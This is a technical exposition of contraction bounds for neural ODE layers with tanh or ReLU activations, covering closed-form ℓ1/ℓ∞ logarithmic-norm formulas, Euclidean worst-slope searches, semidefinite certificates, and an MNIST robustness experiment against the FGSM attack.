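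Switching norms along the way is much worse. In the two-unit ReLU example of the previous section, the Jacobian alternates between two matrices, each with −1 on the diagonal and a single off-diagonal entry of size 10, in opposite corners. The first has a logarithmic norm of −0.9 when the weights are in the ratio 100 to 1, and the second has the same value when the weights are reversed. If we simply multiplied the two decay factors, we would conclude that differences shrink to 17% of their size over each cycle, but some grow about thirteenfold. A valid bound would also need a factor for converting between the norms at every switch.

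The choice of norm also matters for the layers before and after the flow. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) uses the Lipschitz constant of the flow to bound how far a complete network's outputs can differ for two inputs. With a linear layer on each side, the overall constant is at most ‖W_out‖ e^(bT) ‖W_in‖. Here ‖W_in‖ must be the operator norm from the norm of the attack to the norm in which b holds, and ‖W_out‖ must be the operator norm from that norm to the norm of the output. For a classifier that decides by the sign of wᵀx(T) plus a constant, an ℓ∞ bound of r on the change in x(T) limits the change in the score to r times the ℓ1 norm of w, and using the Euclidean norm of w instead would make the certificate invalid.

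## Bounding one tanh or ReLU layer in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms

For a vector field with a single tanh or ReLU layer, the upper bound on μ(Df(x)) that a certificate needs can be computed from the weights with a simple formula. The formula depends on whether the activation function acts before or after the weight matrix.

The firing-rate form is dx/dt = −Cx + σ(Wx + b), with diagonal leak matrix C, weights W and biases b. Its Jacobian is −C + DW, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes s_1, …, s_n, the derivatives of the activation function at the inputs of the n units. Each s_i multiplies row i of W. The Hopfield form is dx/dt = −Cx + Wσ(x) + u, with a constant input u. Its Jacobian is −C + WD, so s_j multiplies column j of W. The names come from neuroscience. Davydov and colleagues explain in their work on continuous-time neural networks that a firing-rate model with ReLU keeps nonnegative states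 nonnegative, so its coordinates can represent firing rates. The coordinates of a Hopfield model can turn negative and represent membrane potentials.

The slope interval [d1, d2] of an activation function runs from the smallest to the largest value of (σ(p) − σ(q))/(p − q) over all pairs p ≠ q. It is [0, 1] for ReLU and, once its endpoints are included, for tanh. The task is to find the largest value of μ(−C + DW) or μ(−C + WD) over all slope matrices D with entries in [d1, d2]. By convexity, the maximum lies at a corner of this box, where every slope is either d1 or d2. With 100 units there are 2^100 corners, about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many to check one by one.

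### Four closed formulas

Davydov and colleagues prove that in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms two matrices do the work of all 2^n corners. Let d̄ be the larger of |d1| and |d2|. Let V1 be the matrix W with its off-diagonal entries multiplied by d̄ and its diagonal entries by d1, and let V2 be the same with d2 on the diagonal. The maxima over all slope matrices D are:

- Firing-rate form, ℓ∞: max μ∞(−C + DW) = the larger of μ∞(−C + d1W) and μ∞(−C + d2W)
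- Hopfield form, ℓ1: max μ1(−C + WD) = the larger of μ1(−C + d1W) and μ1(−C + d2W)
- Hopfield form, ℓ∞: max μ∞(−C + WD) = the larger of μ∞(−C + V1) and μ∞(−C + V2)
- Firing-rate form, ℓ1: max μ1(−C + DW) = the larger of μ1(−C + V1) and μ1(−C + V2)

For tanh and ReLU the ℓ∞ formulas simplify further. Write R_i for the sum of |w_ij| over j ≠ i, the total absolute weight of the connections into unit i from other units. The bound is then the maximum over i of

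- −c_i + max(0, w_ii + R_i) for the firing-rate form,
- −c_i + max(0, w_ii) + R_i for the Hopfield form.

The two expressions agree in every row with w_ii ≥ 0. If w_ii is negative, the Hopfield expression is larger by the smaller of |w_ii| and R_i. In the ℓ1 norm, column sums replace row sums and the two forms swap expressions. The ℓ∞ norm suits the firing-rate form and the ℓ1 norm suits the Hopfield form, because in those pairings a unit's self-inhibition can offset the connections from or to other units.

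Jafarpour and colleagues had proved the ℓ∞ firing-rate and ℓ1 Hopfield formulas for slopes in [0, 1], sharpening earlier results, including one by Fang and Kincaid. The general version also allows negative slopes, which occur in some newer activation functions.

### Why two matrices are enough

Take the firing-rate form in the ℓ∞ norm. Row i of −C + DW contributes

−c_i + s_i w_ii + |s_i| R_i

to the maximum that defines μ∞. The only slope in this expression is s_i. The expression is convex in s_i, so it is largest at d1 or d2. The other slopes have no effect on row i, so they can all take the same value as s_i. The largest value for row i therefore appears in −C + d1W or in −C + d2W, and taking the maximum over all rows gives the formula.

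In the Hopfield form, row i contributes

−c_i + s_i w_ii + Σ |s_j| |w_ij|, summing over j ≠ i.

All n slopes now appear, but each appears in only one term, so the terms can be maximized independently. The off-diagonal terms are largest when |s_j| = d̄, and the diagonal term is largest when s_i is d1 or d2. A single slope matrix can meet all these conditions, so the maximum for the row is the sum of the separate maxima.

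V1 and V2 collect these row maxima, but neither has to equal WD for any D. For example, with slopes in [0, 1], V1 has a zero diagonal and keeps every off-diagonal weight, whereas a slope of 0 in D removes a whole column of W. This doesn't affect the result, because μ∞ is the maximum of values computed separately for each row, and every row of V1 and V2 occurs, up to signs, at some corner.

The ℓ1 formulas follow by transposing, because μ1(A) = μ∞(Aᵀ) and the transpose of WD is DWᵀ. The formulas also hold in a weighted norm such as max_i |x_i|/η_i, if we replace w_ij with w_ijη_j/η_i.

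The argument for the firing-rate form also works when the linear part is not diagonal. For dx/dt = Ax + σ(Wx + b) with a full matrix A, row i contributes a_ii + s_i w_ii + Σ |a_ij + s_i w_ij|, which is still a convex function of s_i alone. The exact maximum in the ℓ∞ norm is therefore the larger of μ∞(A + d1W) and μ∞(A + d2W). This is useful for models with a learned linear term alongside the activation, and it is never looser than bounding the two parts separately by subadditivity.

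### A worked example

Let W have rows (−1, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.2), let C = I, and let each slope lie in [0, 1]. The layer has only two units, so we can check all four corners of [0, 1]² directly. The table lists μ∞ of the Jacobian at each corner.

| s_1, s_2 | Firing-rate form | Hopfield form |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The maxima are −0.3 for dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx) and +0.5 for dx/dt = −x + Wσ(x). The closed formulas give the same values. In the firing-rate form, w_ii + R_i is 0.5 in the first row and 0.7 in the second, so the bound is −1 + 0.7 = −0.3. In the Hopfield form, the first row gives the maximum, −1 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.5.

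For the Hopfield column, checking only D = 0 and D = I, as the firing-rate formula allows, would give −0.3 and certify contraction that does not occur in this norm. The worst case is the mixed corner, where unit 1 has slope 0 and so loses its self-inhibition, while unit 2 still drives it with weight 1.5. With ReLU, this happens near the state (−1, 1). If a second trajectory starts 0.01 lower in both coordinates, the gap in the first coordinate grows at the rate −0.01 + 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is half its size per unit of time.

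Replacing the logarithmic norm of the learned part with an ordinary norm would give a bound of −1 + ‖W‖∞ = 1.5 for both forms. The ℓ1 norm also gives a poor bound, 0.7 for both forms, because the second column of W has a positive diagonal entry and a large weight above it. Other activation functions change the ℓ∞ bounds as follows.

| Activation | Slope interval | Firing-rate form | Hopfield form |
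|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic sigmoid | [0, 0.25] | −0.825 | −0.625 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 below zero | [0.1, 1] | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| tanh, ReLU | [0, 1] | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)) | about [−0.1, 1.1] | −0.23 | 0.75 |

Hopfield trajectories can converge even when the ℓ∞ bound for the Hopfield form is positive. If x follows the firing-rate equation with C = I, then z = Wx + b satisfies dz/dt = −z + Wσ(z) + b, which is a Hopfield equation with the same weights. When W is invertible, every Hopfield trajectory has this form, so the Hopfield model contracts at rate 0.3 in the norm ‖W⁻¹z‖∞. Converting to the plain ℓ∞ norm at the start and the end multiplies the bound by ‖W‖∞‖W⁻¹‖∞, about 4.5 here. After five time units, the converted bound limits the separation to about 1.0 times its initial value, compared with 12 times for the direct bound e^(0.5t). The direct bound is smaller for times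 below about 1.9. The change of variables requires the same leak in every coordinate, and the factor from converting norms can be very large if W is close to singular.

### Why a plain layer needs help

A plain layer has no leak, so its equation is dx/dt = σ(Wx + b) (the firing-rate form) or dx/dt = Wσ(x) (the Hopfield form). If the slopes of its activation function reach or approach 0, its global bound cannot be negative in any norm. In the Hopfield form, some states bring the slopes of all units to 0 or near it at the same time. The diagonal matrix of slopes D is then zero or close to it, and so is the Jacobian. The logarithmic norm of the zero matrix is 0, so the bound cannot be below 0. The same argument holds for the firing-rate form if W is invertible. If W is singular, the Jacobian DW is singular for every D, so it has an eigenvalue of 0 and its logarithmic norm is at least 0.

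In the ℓ∞ norm, Jafarpour and colleagues give the one-sided Lipschitz constant of σ(Wx + b) as the larger of μ∞(W) and 0. Strong self-inhibition in the weights can therefore lower this constant to 0 but not below it.

The scalar equation dx/dt = tanh(−5x) illustrates the reason. Its slope at the origin is −5, and every trajectory converges to 0. But two trajectories that start at 10 and 11 both move left at almost exactly speed 1, so they stay about 1 apart until the first one nears the origin. Starting further out makes this phase last as long as we like, so no single negative exponential rate bounds the distance between every pair of trajectories. The ReLU case is even simpler, because dx/dt = ReLU(−x) leaves every positive state where it is.

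There are three ways to get a negative bound: a leak term, an activation function whose slope never falls below a positive constant, and a restriction to a region where the slopes stay away from 0.

If every unit has the same leak rate c, the ℓ∞ bound for the firing-rate form is −c + max(0, μ∞(W)), so the layer is contracting if c is positive and exceeds μ∞(W). If the leak rates differ, each unit must satisfy c_i > 0 and c_i > w_ii + R_i, so the leak and any self-inhibition together must outweigh the connections from other units.

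The corner D = 0 also limits the guaranteed rate to at most the smallest c_i. Proskurnikov, Davydov and Bullo (2022), in *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited*, make the corresponding point for a linear system with nonlinear feedback. Zero feedback satisfies the slope condition, so a guarantee that covers every permitted nonlinearity requires the linear part to contract at the claimed rate by itself. A learned layer can therefore lower the contraction rate guaranteed by the leak, but can raise it only if the slopes have a positive lower bound.

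If w_ii + R_i ≤ 0 in every row, then the term s_i(w_ii + R_i) is at most 0 for every s_i ≥ 0, so the firing-rate form attains the full rate, the smallest c_i, for any nondecreasing activation function, however steep. Davydov and colleagues use this to cover functions with unbounded slope, such as the square of ReLU.

A designer can also build the condition into the weights. Jafarpour and colleagues show that the matrices with μ∞(W) ≤ γ are exactly those of the form

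W = T − diag(Σ_j |t_ij|) + γI,

where T is any square matrix and the diagonal matrix contains the row sums of its absolute values. Training can then adjust T freely, and with γ < c the firing-rate layer stays contracting throughout. They tested this constraint on implicit networks, whose output is the equilibrium of a firing-rate model with C = I. On MNIST, with 100 ReLU units, the average best accuracy over five runs was 97.72% under μ∞(W) ≤ 0.95 and 97.21% under ‖W‖∞ ≤ 0.95. Both constraints guarantee the same contraction rate of 0.05, but the logarithmic norm allows more weight matrices, including ones with large negative diagonal entries. The gain is small on this easy dataset.

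If the activation's slope is at least d1 > 0, a plain layer can contract, but only if W has a negative logarithmic norm. The bound in the ℓ∞ firing-rate and ℓ1 Hopfield formulas is then d1μ(W). Take W with rows (−3, 1) and (0, −2), for which μ∞(W) = −2 and μ1(W) = −1, and a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs. The bound is −0.2 for dx/dt = σ(Wx + b) in the ℓ∞ norm and −0.1 for dx/dt = Wσ(x) in the ℓ1 norm. With slope 0.01 for negative inputs, both rates would be ten times smaller, so over a short time T the slope floor hardly reduces the separation between trajectories.

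For dx/dt = Wσ(x) in the ℓ∞ norm, a positive minimum slope d1 is often not enough to make the bound negative. The bound multiplies a negative diagonal entry by the smallest slope and the sizes of the other entries by the largest, so the first row gives −0.3 + 1 = 0.7. The bound is negative only if every w_ii is negative and |w_ii| is more than d2/d1 times R_i, where d2/d1 = 10 for this activation.

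The slope of tanh is at least 0.42 as long as every unit's input stays between −1 and 1. With the same W, the layer dx/dt = tanh(Wx + b) has the local ℓ∞ bound 0.42 × (−2) = −0.84 on the region where this holds. To certify contraction, one must also prove that the trajectories remain in that region. For ReLU, restricting the region improves the bound only if units stay switched on throughout it.

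### Changes that keep the bound valid

The formulas use only the endpoints of the slope interval, so the same bound applies to every activation function with slopes in that interval, and different units may use different functions. Davydov and colleagues call this absolute contraction. A certificate for a ReLU layer remains valid if ReLU is replaced by tanh, or by a chip's piecewise-linear approximation of tanh, provided the approximation's slopes stay between 0 and 1.

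Pruning also cannot raise the bound if it removes a connection between two different units or a whole unit. Removing the connection lowers some R_i and leaves the other terms unchanged, while removing a unit deletes a row and a column. Removing a unit's connection to itself can raise the bound if w_ii is negative. Deleting the entry −1 from the example matrix raises the firing-rate bound from −0.3 to +0.5.

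Euclidean stability conditions lack this robustness to pruning. Davydov and colleagues consider a three-unit Hopfield network with C = I and the weights

W = rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, 15) and (−1, −15, 0).

This matrix is antisymmetric, so μ2(W) = 0 and μ2(−I + W) = −1, which by a known theorem ensures a unique and globally stable equilibrium. Setting the entry −15 to zero gives −I + W an eigenvalue of about 1.2, so the pruned network is unstable when all slopes are 1. The ℓ∞ bound for the original network is −1 + 16 = 15, so it could not have certified that network. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ bounds ignore the signs of the connections between units, so cancellation between opposing connections does not lower them, and pruning such connections cannot invalidate them.

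### When the formulas are exact

The formulas give the maximum over all slope matrices in the box. This equals the network's one-sided Lipschitz constant if the states can produce, or come arbitrarily close to, every pattern of slopes. In the Hopfield form they always can, because the slope of unit j depends only on x_j. In the firing-rate form the slopes depend on Wx + b, which takes every value if W has full row rank. For a square W, this means W is invertible, which Davydov and colleagues assume in their exact results for the firing-rate model. If W is singular, Wx + b stays in a lower-dimensional plane, and some slope patterns may never occur. In that case, Davydov and colleagues claim only upper bounds.

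By the row argument, the firing-rate formula is exact in the ℓ∞ norm even when W is singular. The only slope in row i of the Jacobian is s_i, so it doesn't matter which slopes occur together. The input of unit i takes every real value unless row i of W is zero, and then s_i has no effect because it multiplies that row.

In the ℓ1 norm, a singular W can make the firing-rate formula loose. Let C = I and let W have the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The inputs of the two units are x_1 + b_1 and −x_1 + b_2. The first column of the Jacobian contributes −1 + s_1 + s_2, so the formula gives 1. The true one-sided Lipschitz constant is 1 only if both slopes can equal 1 at the same state, which depends on the biases and the activation function.

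| Biases | Formula | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b = (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |

With zero biases, the two ReLU units are never on together, but both tanh units have slope 1 at x_1 = 0. With biases of 1, both ReLU units are on when x_1 is between −1 and 1. The inputs of the two tanh units always add up to 2, so they can't both be zero and the units can't both have slope 1.

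If every slope pattern is reachable, tanh and ReLU have the same global constant for the same weights, because the closure of both slope intervals is [0, 1]. They differ in how much of the state space comes close to the worst case. A ReLU unit has slope 1 on half of the input line, so two trajectories can stay in the worst pattern for a long time. A tanh unit has slope 1 only at an input of zero, and the slope falls to 0.42 by an input of 1. The global bound is therefore often looser for tanh, and restricting the region tightens it more.

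An external input can make more slope patterns reachable. If the argument of σ is Wx + Bu and the bound must hold for every u, the exactness condition is that the matrix [W B] has full row rank. In the last example with B = I, u can be chosen to produce either row of the table, and the constant that covers all inputs is 1 for both activation functions.

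## Bounding one tanh or ReLU layer in the Euclidean norm

Checking two matrices is enough to cover all 2^n corners of the box of slopes in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, but not in the Euclidean norm. There, a verifier can search for the worst corner, which gives a number that may be too low, or solve a semidefinite program, which gives a valid bound that may be too high. The formulas below omit biases because they do not change the box of slopes.

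### Why two matrices are no longer enough

The Euclidean logarithmic norm of a matrix A is the largest value of xᵀAx over vectors x of length 1. For the firing-rate Jacobian −C + DW, this quantity is

xᵀ(−C + DW)x = −Σ c_i x_i² + Σ s_i x_i(Wx)_i.

For a fixed x, each slope can be chosen independently: s_i should be as large as possible if x_i(Wx)_i is positive and as small as possible if it is negative. But the best x depends on the slopes, because it is the leading eigenvector of the symmetric part of DW. The off-diagonal entries of that matrix are (s_i w_ij + s_j w_ji)/2, so each slope affects a whole row and column. Changing one slope therefore changes the eigenvector, which can reverse the best choice for every other unit.

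The two ReLU units from the first section show the effect. There C = I and W has the rows (0, 10) and (−10, 0). The Jacobian has μ2 = −1 for D = 0, and also for D = I, because the opposite weights cancel in the symmetric part. With slopes 1 and 0, only the weight 10 remains. The symmetric part has the rows (−1, 5) and (5, −1), and μ2 is 4. Testing only D = 0 and D = I would wrongly certify contraction at rate 1 in a system where differences between trajectories can grow thirteenfold per cycle.

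μ2(W) also does not measure how sensitive a layer is to its activation slopes. Guglielmi and colleagues give a two-unit example in which W has negative diagonal entries and off-diagonal entries k and −k. μ2(W) equals the larger diagonal entry for every k, but as k grows, a smaller difference between the two slopes is enough to make the layer expand distances.

The maximum still lies at a corner, by convexity. For a layer with 64 units there are about 1.8 × 10^19 corners.

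### Searching for the worst slopes

Guglielmi and colleagues study the plain layer dx/dt = σ(Wx), with the activation scaled so that its slopes lie in [m, 1] for some slope floor m. Let x be the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DW, and suppose this eigenvalue is simple. Raising s_i by a small amount δ then raises the eigenvalue by δx_i(Wx)_i, to first order. The method lets every slope move at that rate,

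ds_i/dτ = x_i(Wx)_i,

where τ is an artificial time. A slope that reaches m or 1 stays there as long as its rate points out of the interval. The algorithm follows this flow in Euler steps and shortens any step that fails to increase the eigenvalue. At a corner, it can stop once every slope at 1 has a positive rate and every slope at m has a negative one.

Guglielmi and colleagues prove that, when μ2(W) < 0 and the eigenvalue is simple, the search can end with a slope s_i strictly inside its interval only if x_i(Wx)_i = 0. Otherwise a small change of s_i in one direction would increase the eigenvalue. For typical weights no such product is zero. Even when one is, convexity implies that moving the slope to either end of its interval cannot lower the eigenvalue, so the search needs to consider only corners.

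De Marinis and Guglielmi use a faster variant when the weights have changed only slightly since the last search. It simultaneously sets every slope with a positive rate to 1 and every slope with a negative rate to m, then recomputes the eigenvector and repeats. In their experiments they allow at most 20 repetitions before returning to the gradient flow. No jump can lower the eigenvalue, because the eigenvalue is a convex function of the slopes and so never falls below its tangent plane, and each jump goes to the corner where that plane is highest.

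In the 3×3 example of Guglielmi and colleagues, W has the rows (−2, 1, 2), (−1, −3, 1) and (0, 4, −3). When all slopes equal 1, μ2 is −0.206. With m = 0.9 and starting slopes (0.9, 0.9, 1), μ2 is −0.152 and the three rates are 0.459, −1.052 and 0.381. The first slope is at the floor m but has a positive rate, so it jumps to 1. The new corner (1, 0.9, 1) passes the stopping test, with μ2 = −0.106.

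### The smallest slope floor

An outer iteration then finds m*, the smallest slope floor for which the layer never expands Euclidean distances. Write M(m) for the maximum of μ2(DW) when the slopes lie in [m, 1]. The task is to solve M(m) = 0. If the worst corner keeps its pattern as m varies slightly, only the slopes at the floor move, and the derivative of M is the sum of x_i(Wx)_i over those units. The inner search has already computed these numbers, so a Newton step,

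new m = m − M(m)/M′(m),

costs almost nothing extra. In the 3×3 example the iteration starts at 0.9 and goes to 0.7979, 0.80234 and 0.802344, so m* ≈ 0.8023. When the pattern changes between steps, the algorithm can fall back on bisection.

This floor is so restrictive that the activation has to be almost linear. A leaky ReLU meets it with a slope of 0.81 for negative inputs but not with a slope of 0.79. For ReLU, with slopes in [0, 1], the maximum over all eight corners is 1.253, at the slopes (1, 0, 1), so switching off the second unit turns a contracting layer into an expanding one. A uniform leak would have to exceed 1.253 to restore contraction in the Euclidean norm, whereas the ℓ∞ formula for the same weights requires only a leak above 1.

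### Local optima

The stopping test establishes only that no nearby slope matrix is worse. Guglielmi and colleagues point this out with the weights

W = rows (−3, 1, 1.5), (−1, −1, 3) and (−1, −3, 0)

and slopes in [0.2, 1]. Three different corners pass the test. The table lists μ2(DW) at each of them, and the value that results if the layer also has a leak of 1 in every coordinate.

| Slopes | μ2(DW) | With leak 1 |
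|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 1.1427 | 0.143 |
| 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.8764 | −0.124 |
| 0.2, 1, 0.2 | 0.8237 | −0.176 |

If a search ends at the second or third corner, the layer appears to be contracting, but at the first corner some differences grow. Any error makes the layer look more contracting than it is, because the value at any corner is at most the maximum. A search can refute a claimed upper bound but cannot prove one. Restarting from many random corners makes the search less likely to miss the maximum, but the result is still only a lower bound.

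The same problem can arise during training, when each search starts from the previous answer. In an example by De Marinis and Guglielmi, the weights change continuously, and for a while two corners are both local maxima. Their algorithm stays at the old corner until that corner is no longer a local maximum, so it can keep returning the old corner even after the other corner has a larger value.

### An upper bound from the slope inequality

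A valid bound has to cover all slopes at once. Let x and y be two states of dx/dt = −Cx + σ(Wx), with slopes in [0, 1]. Write v = x − y and w = σ(Wx) − σ(Wy). For each unit, w_i lies between 0 and (Wv)_i, which is equivalent to

w_i((Wv)_i − w_i) ≥ 0.

Let P be a symmetric positive definite matrix, and let √(vᵀPv) be the distance, which is Euclidean when P = I. Half the squared distance changes at the rate vᵀP(−Cv + w), so b is a valid one-sided Lipschitz constant if this rate is at most b vᵀPv for all v and w that satisfy the slope inequalities.

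To remove the side conditions, multiply the inequality for unit i by a number t_i ≥ 0 and add the results to the rate. The added terms are never negative, so it is enough to have

vᵀP(−Cv + w) − b vᵀPv + Σ t_i w_i((Wv)_i − w_i) ≤ 0

for all vectors v and w, related or not. The left side is a quadratic form in v and w. Let T be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers t_i (in this section T never means the final time). The inequality holds if and only if the matrix with the block rows

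- (−PC − CP − 2bP, P + WᵀT)
- (P + TW, −2T)

is negative semidefinite. For the Hopfield form dx/dt = −Cx + Wσ(x), the off-diagonal blocks become PW + T and its transpose.

For a fixed P, the matrix depends linearly on b and T, so finding the smallest b is a semidefinite program. If P is also a variable, the product bP makes the matrix nonlinear. It is still linear in P and T for each fixed b, so the verifier can bisect on b. The resulting bound holds in the norm defined by P, and converting it to Euclidean distance multiplies it by at most the square root of P's condition number.

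When P = I and all t_i are positive, eliminating w gives the smallest valid b for that T explicitly:

b(T) = the largest eigenvalue of −C + ¼(T⁻¹ + W + Wᵀ + WᵀTW).

For a slope interval [d1, d2], the W + Wᵀ term is multiplied by d1 + d2 and the WᵀTW term by (d2 − d1)². Every positive T gives a valid bound, so a semidefinite solver only has to find a good one. Rounding errors in the solver's T don't invalidate the bound, provided the verifier recomputes b(T) and rigorously bounds the eigenvalue in it from above.

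A crude choice needs no solver at all. Setting every t_i to 1/‖W‖2 shows that, with a uniform leak c,

b = −c + (‖W‖2 + μ2(W))/2

is valid. The reason is simple: D differs from I/2 by a diagonal matrix of norm at most 1/2, so μ2(DW) is at most half of μ2(W) plus half of ‖W‖2. The next table compares the methods on the 3×3 matrix with m* ≈ 0.8023, for slopes in [0, 1] and no leak.

| Method | Result | Valid bound? |
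|---|---|---|
| Only D = 0 and D = I | 0 | no |
| Ordinary norm ‖W‖2 | 5.89 | yes |
| (‖W‖2 + μ2(W))/2 | 2.84 | yes |
| b(T) with the best T | 1.253 | yes |
| All eight corners | 1.253 | yes, exact |

The best T here has the diagonal entries 0.222, 0.360 and 0.231, and the bound it gives equals the exact maximum.

### From a search result to a proof

Those three numbers come from the search. Suppose it ends at some corner with leading eigenvector x, and neither x_i nor (Wx)_i is zero for any unit. Set

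t_i = |x_i| / ((d2 − d1)|(Wx)_i|)

and compute b(T). This choice makes x an eigenvector of the matrix in the formula for b(T), with the corner's own value as its eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is the largest, the upper bound equals the lower bound, and the corner is proved to be a global maximum. If it is not, b(T) is still a valid bound, just a larger one.

For the weights with three local maxima, slopes in [0.2, 1] and no leak, the test gives:

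| Slopes | Value at the corner | b(T) from its eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 1.143 | 1.143 |
| 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.876 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 1, 0.2 | 0.824 | 1.96 |

The first row proves that 1.143 is the maximum. In the other two rows, the mismatch means the search may have stopped too early. The same test confirms m* ≈ 0.8023 for the other matrix. The test takes one more eigenvalue computation after the search, so there is little reason to skip it before reporting a corner's value.

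The test can also fail at the true maximum. Take three units that influence each other in a ring, with

W = rows (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0),

and slopes in [0, 1]. The largest value over all corners is 1/√2, about 0.707. Because the three units are interchangeable and b(T) is a convex function of the multipliers, the best T has three equal entries. It gives √3/2, about 0.866. With a leak of 0.8, the layer contracts at rate 0.093 in the Euclidean norm, but for P = I the semidefinite condition can prove only that differences grow at a rate of at most 0.066.

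### The S-lemma and LipSDP

Control theorists call adding multiplied constraints the S-procedure. It is a form of duality in which each choice of nonnegative multipliers gives an upper bound on the constrained maximum, though even the best choice may not reach it. Proskurnikov and colleagues prove the upper bound for general norms, using weak pairings in place of inner products. They also restate Yakubovich's S-lemma, which says that the best bound equals the maximum in a Euclidean problem with a single quadratic constraint, provided some vector satisfies the constraint strictly. The semidefinite condition is therefore exact, for any given P, for a linear system with one nonlinear unit in its feedback loop. A layer with n units has n constraints, and in the ring, three constraints leave a gap between the best bound and the maximum. The results of Proskurnikov and colleagues do not require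 b to be negative, so the method works equally well for bounding the growth of a layer that does not contract.

LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds the ordinary Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network, uses the same slope inequality. For the single map from x to σ(Wx), it requires the matrix with block rows (−L²I, WᵀT) and (TW, I − 2T) to be negative semidefinite. This bounds the length of w relative to the length of v. The one-sided condition bounds the inner product of w and v relative to the squared length of v, so it has P in its off-diagonal blocks and b can be negative.

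Two findings about LipSDP also apply to the one-sided constant. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) state the LipSDP condition with a diagonal T, which avoids the counterexamples to an earlier version that used a full matrix of multipliers. Anyone who adapts LipSDP code to the one-sided constant should check which version it implements. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) avoid the solver by choosing the multipliers with closed formulas, and they show that the product of the layers' norms corresponds to one such choice. The bound with (‖W‖2 + μ2(W))/2 for the one-sided constant also comes from a closed-form choice of multipliers and needs no solver.

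### Symmetric weights

When W is symmetric and the verifier can choose P, the problem has an exact solution. In *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights*, Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues (2023) consider firing-rate and Hopfield models with C = I and slopes in [0, 1]. If the largest eigenvalue α(W) is positive, they construct a weighted Euclidean norm in which the firing-rate model has a one-sided Lipschitz constant of at most −1 + α(W). No norm can give a smaller bound over the whole box of slopes, because the Jacobian at the corner D = I has the eigenvalue −1 + α(W).

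The semidefinite condition gives a short proof, with a slightly different norm. With T = I, b = −1 + α(W) and the positive definite matrix P = 2α(W)I − W, the condition reduces to (P + W)² ≼ 4α(W)P, where ≼ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. Since P + W = 2α(W)I, this is equivalent to W ≼ α(W)I, which holds by the definition of α(W).

If α(W) is negative, the constant is at most −1 in the norm √(−xᵀWx). If α(W) is zero, Centorrino and colleagues obtain a bound within ε of −1 for any ε > 0. For the Hopfield form with invertible W, they obtain the same rates when α(W) is nonzero, but the norm differs when α(W) is positive. The shift rule extends all these results to any uniform leak. Centorrino and colleagues leave unequal leak rates to future work.

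The ordinary Euclidean norm can give a much worse bound, even for symmetric weights. Let W have the rows (0, 4) and (4, −15), with a leak of 1.5 in both coordinates. The eigenvalues of W are 1 and −16, so the weighted bound is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. In the ordinary norm, the worst corner is (1, 0), where μ2(DW) = 2, and the bound is −1.5 + 2 = +0.5. P has the eigenvalues 1 and 18, so converting back to ordinary distance multiplies the weighted bound by √18, about 4.2. The converted bound, 4.2e^(−0.5t), is smaller than the ordinary bound, e^(0.5t), from about t = 1.4 onwards.

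### Stabilising a classifier during training

Guglielmi and colleagues applied their method to an MNIST digit classifier in 2024. A linear layer reduced each image from 784 pixels to 64 numbers, the flow dx/dt = σ(Wx + bias) transformed them for one unit of time, and a final layer assigned the digit. The activation was a smoothed leaky ReLU whose slope was never less than 0.1. The program computed m* after initialisation and after every gradient step. If m* exceeded 0.1, the program subtracted from W the smallest multiple of the identity that brought m* down to 0.1.

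Subtracting δI from W lowers μ2(DW) by at least 0.1δ, because every slope is at least 0.1. A plain layer with nonnegative slopes can contract in the Euclidean norm only if every diagonal weight is negative, because xᵀDWx equals s_i w_ii when x is the i-th coordinate vector. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) derives a sufficient condition for contraction that also requires a negative diagonal. The paper turns this condition into a penalty on the weights, which avoids computing Jacobians during training.

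The team then attacked the trained classifiers with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. SODEF is an earlier neural ODE defence that places a stable equilibrium at each class. The last model uses the vector field −Wᵀσ(Wx + bias).

| Model | ε = 0 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 |
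|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural ODE | 97.07 | 89.27 | 65.59 | 34.3 |
| Stabilised by shifting W | 96.84 | 91.88 | 80.49 | 57.69 |
| SODEF | 97.07 | 89.32 | 67.21 | 38.93 |
| −Wᵀσ(Wx + bias) | 93.21 | 81.96 | 63.81 | 35.65 |

At ε = 0.06, the stabilised network classified 57.7% of the images correctly and the standard one 34.3%, while the stabilised network's accuracy on clean images was about 0.2 percentage points lower. These figures measure robustness to one attack that takes a single gradient step. A stronger attack could lower both, and they do not certify robustness for any image. The program's m* came from a local search, so the training did not prove that the flow is non-expanding. Even a proof for the flow would not cover the two outer layers, which can amplify a perturbation. A Euclidean certificate would also have to cover perturbations of length 1.68, the Euclidean length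 of a 0.06 shift in each of 784 pixels.

The last row of the table shows that a guarantee for the flow alone may achieve little. The Jacobian of that vector field is −WᵀDW, which is symmetric and negative semidefinite for all nonnegative slopes, so its μ2 is at most 0 without any search. Yet the model's accuracy at ε = 0.06 was barely above that of the standard network.

The activation function's formula, as printed in 2024, also jumps by about 0.77 where the piece with slope 0.1 begins, so it violates every slope bound. The 2025 paper by De Marinis and Guglielmi adds the constant that closes the gap, so the jump may only be a misprint.

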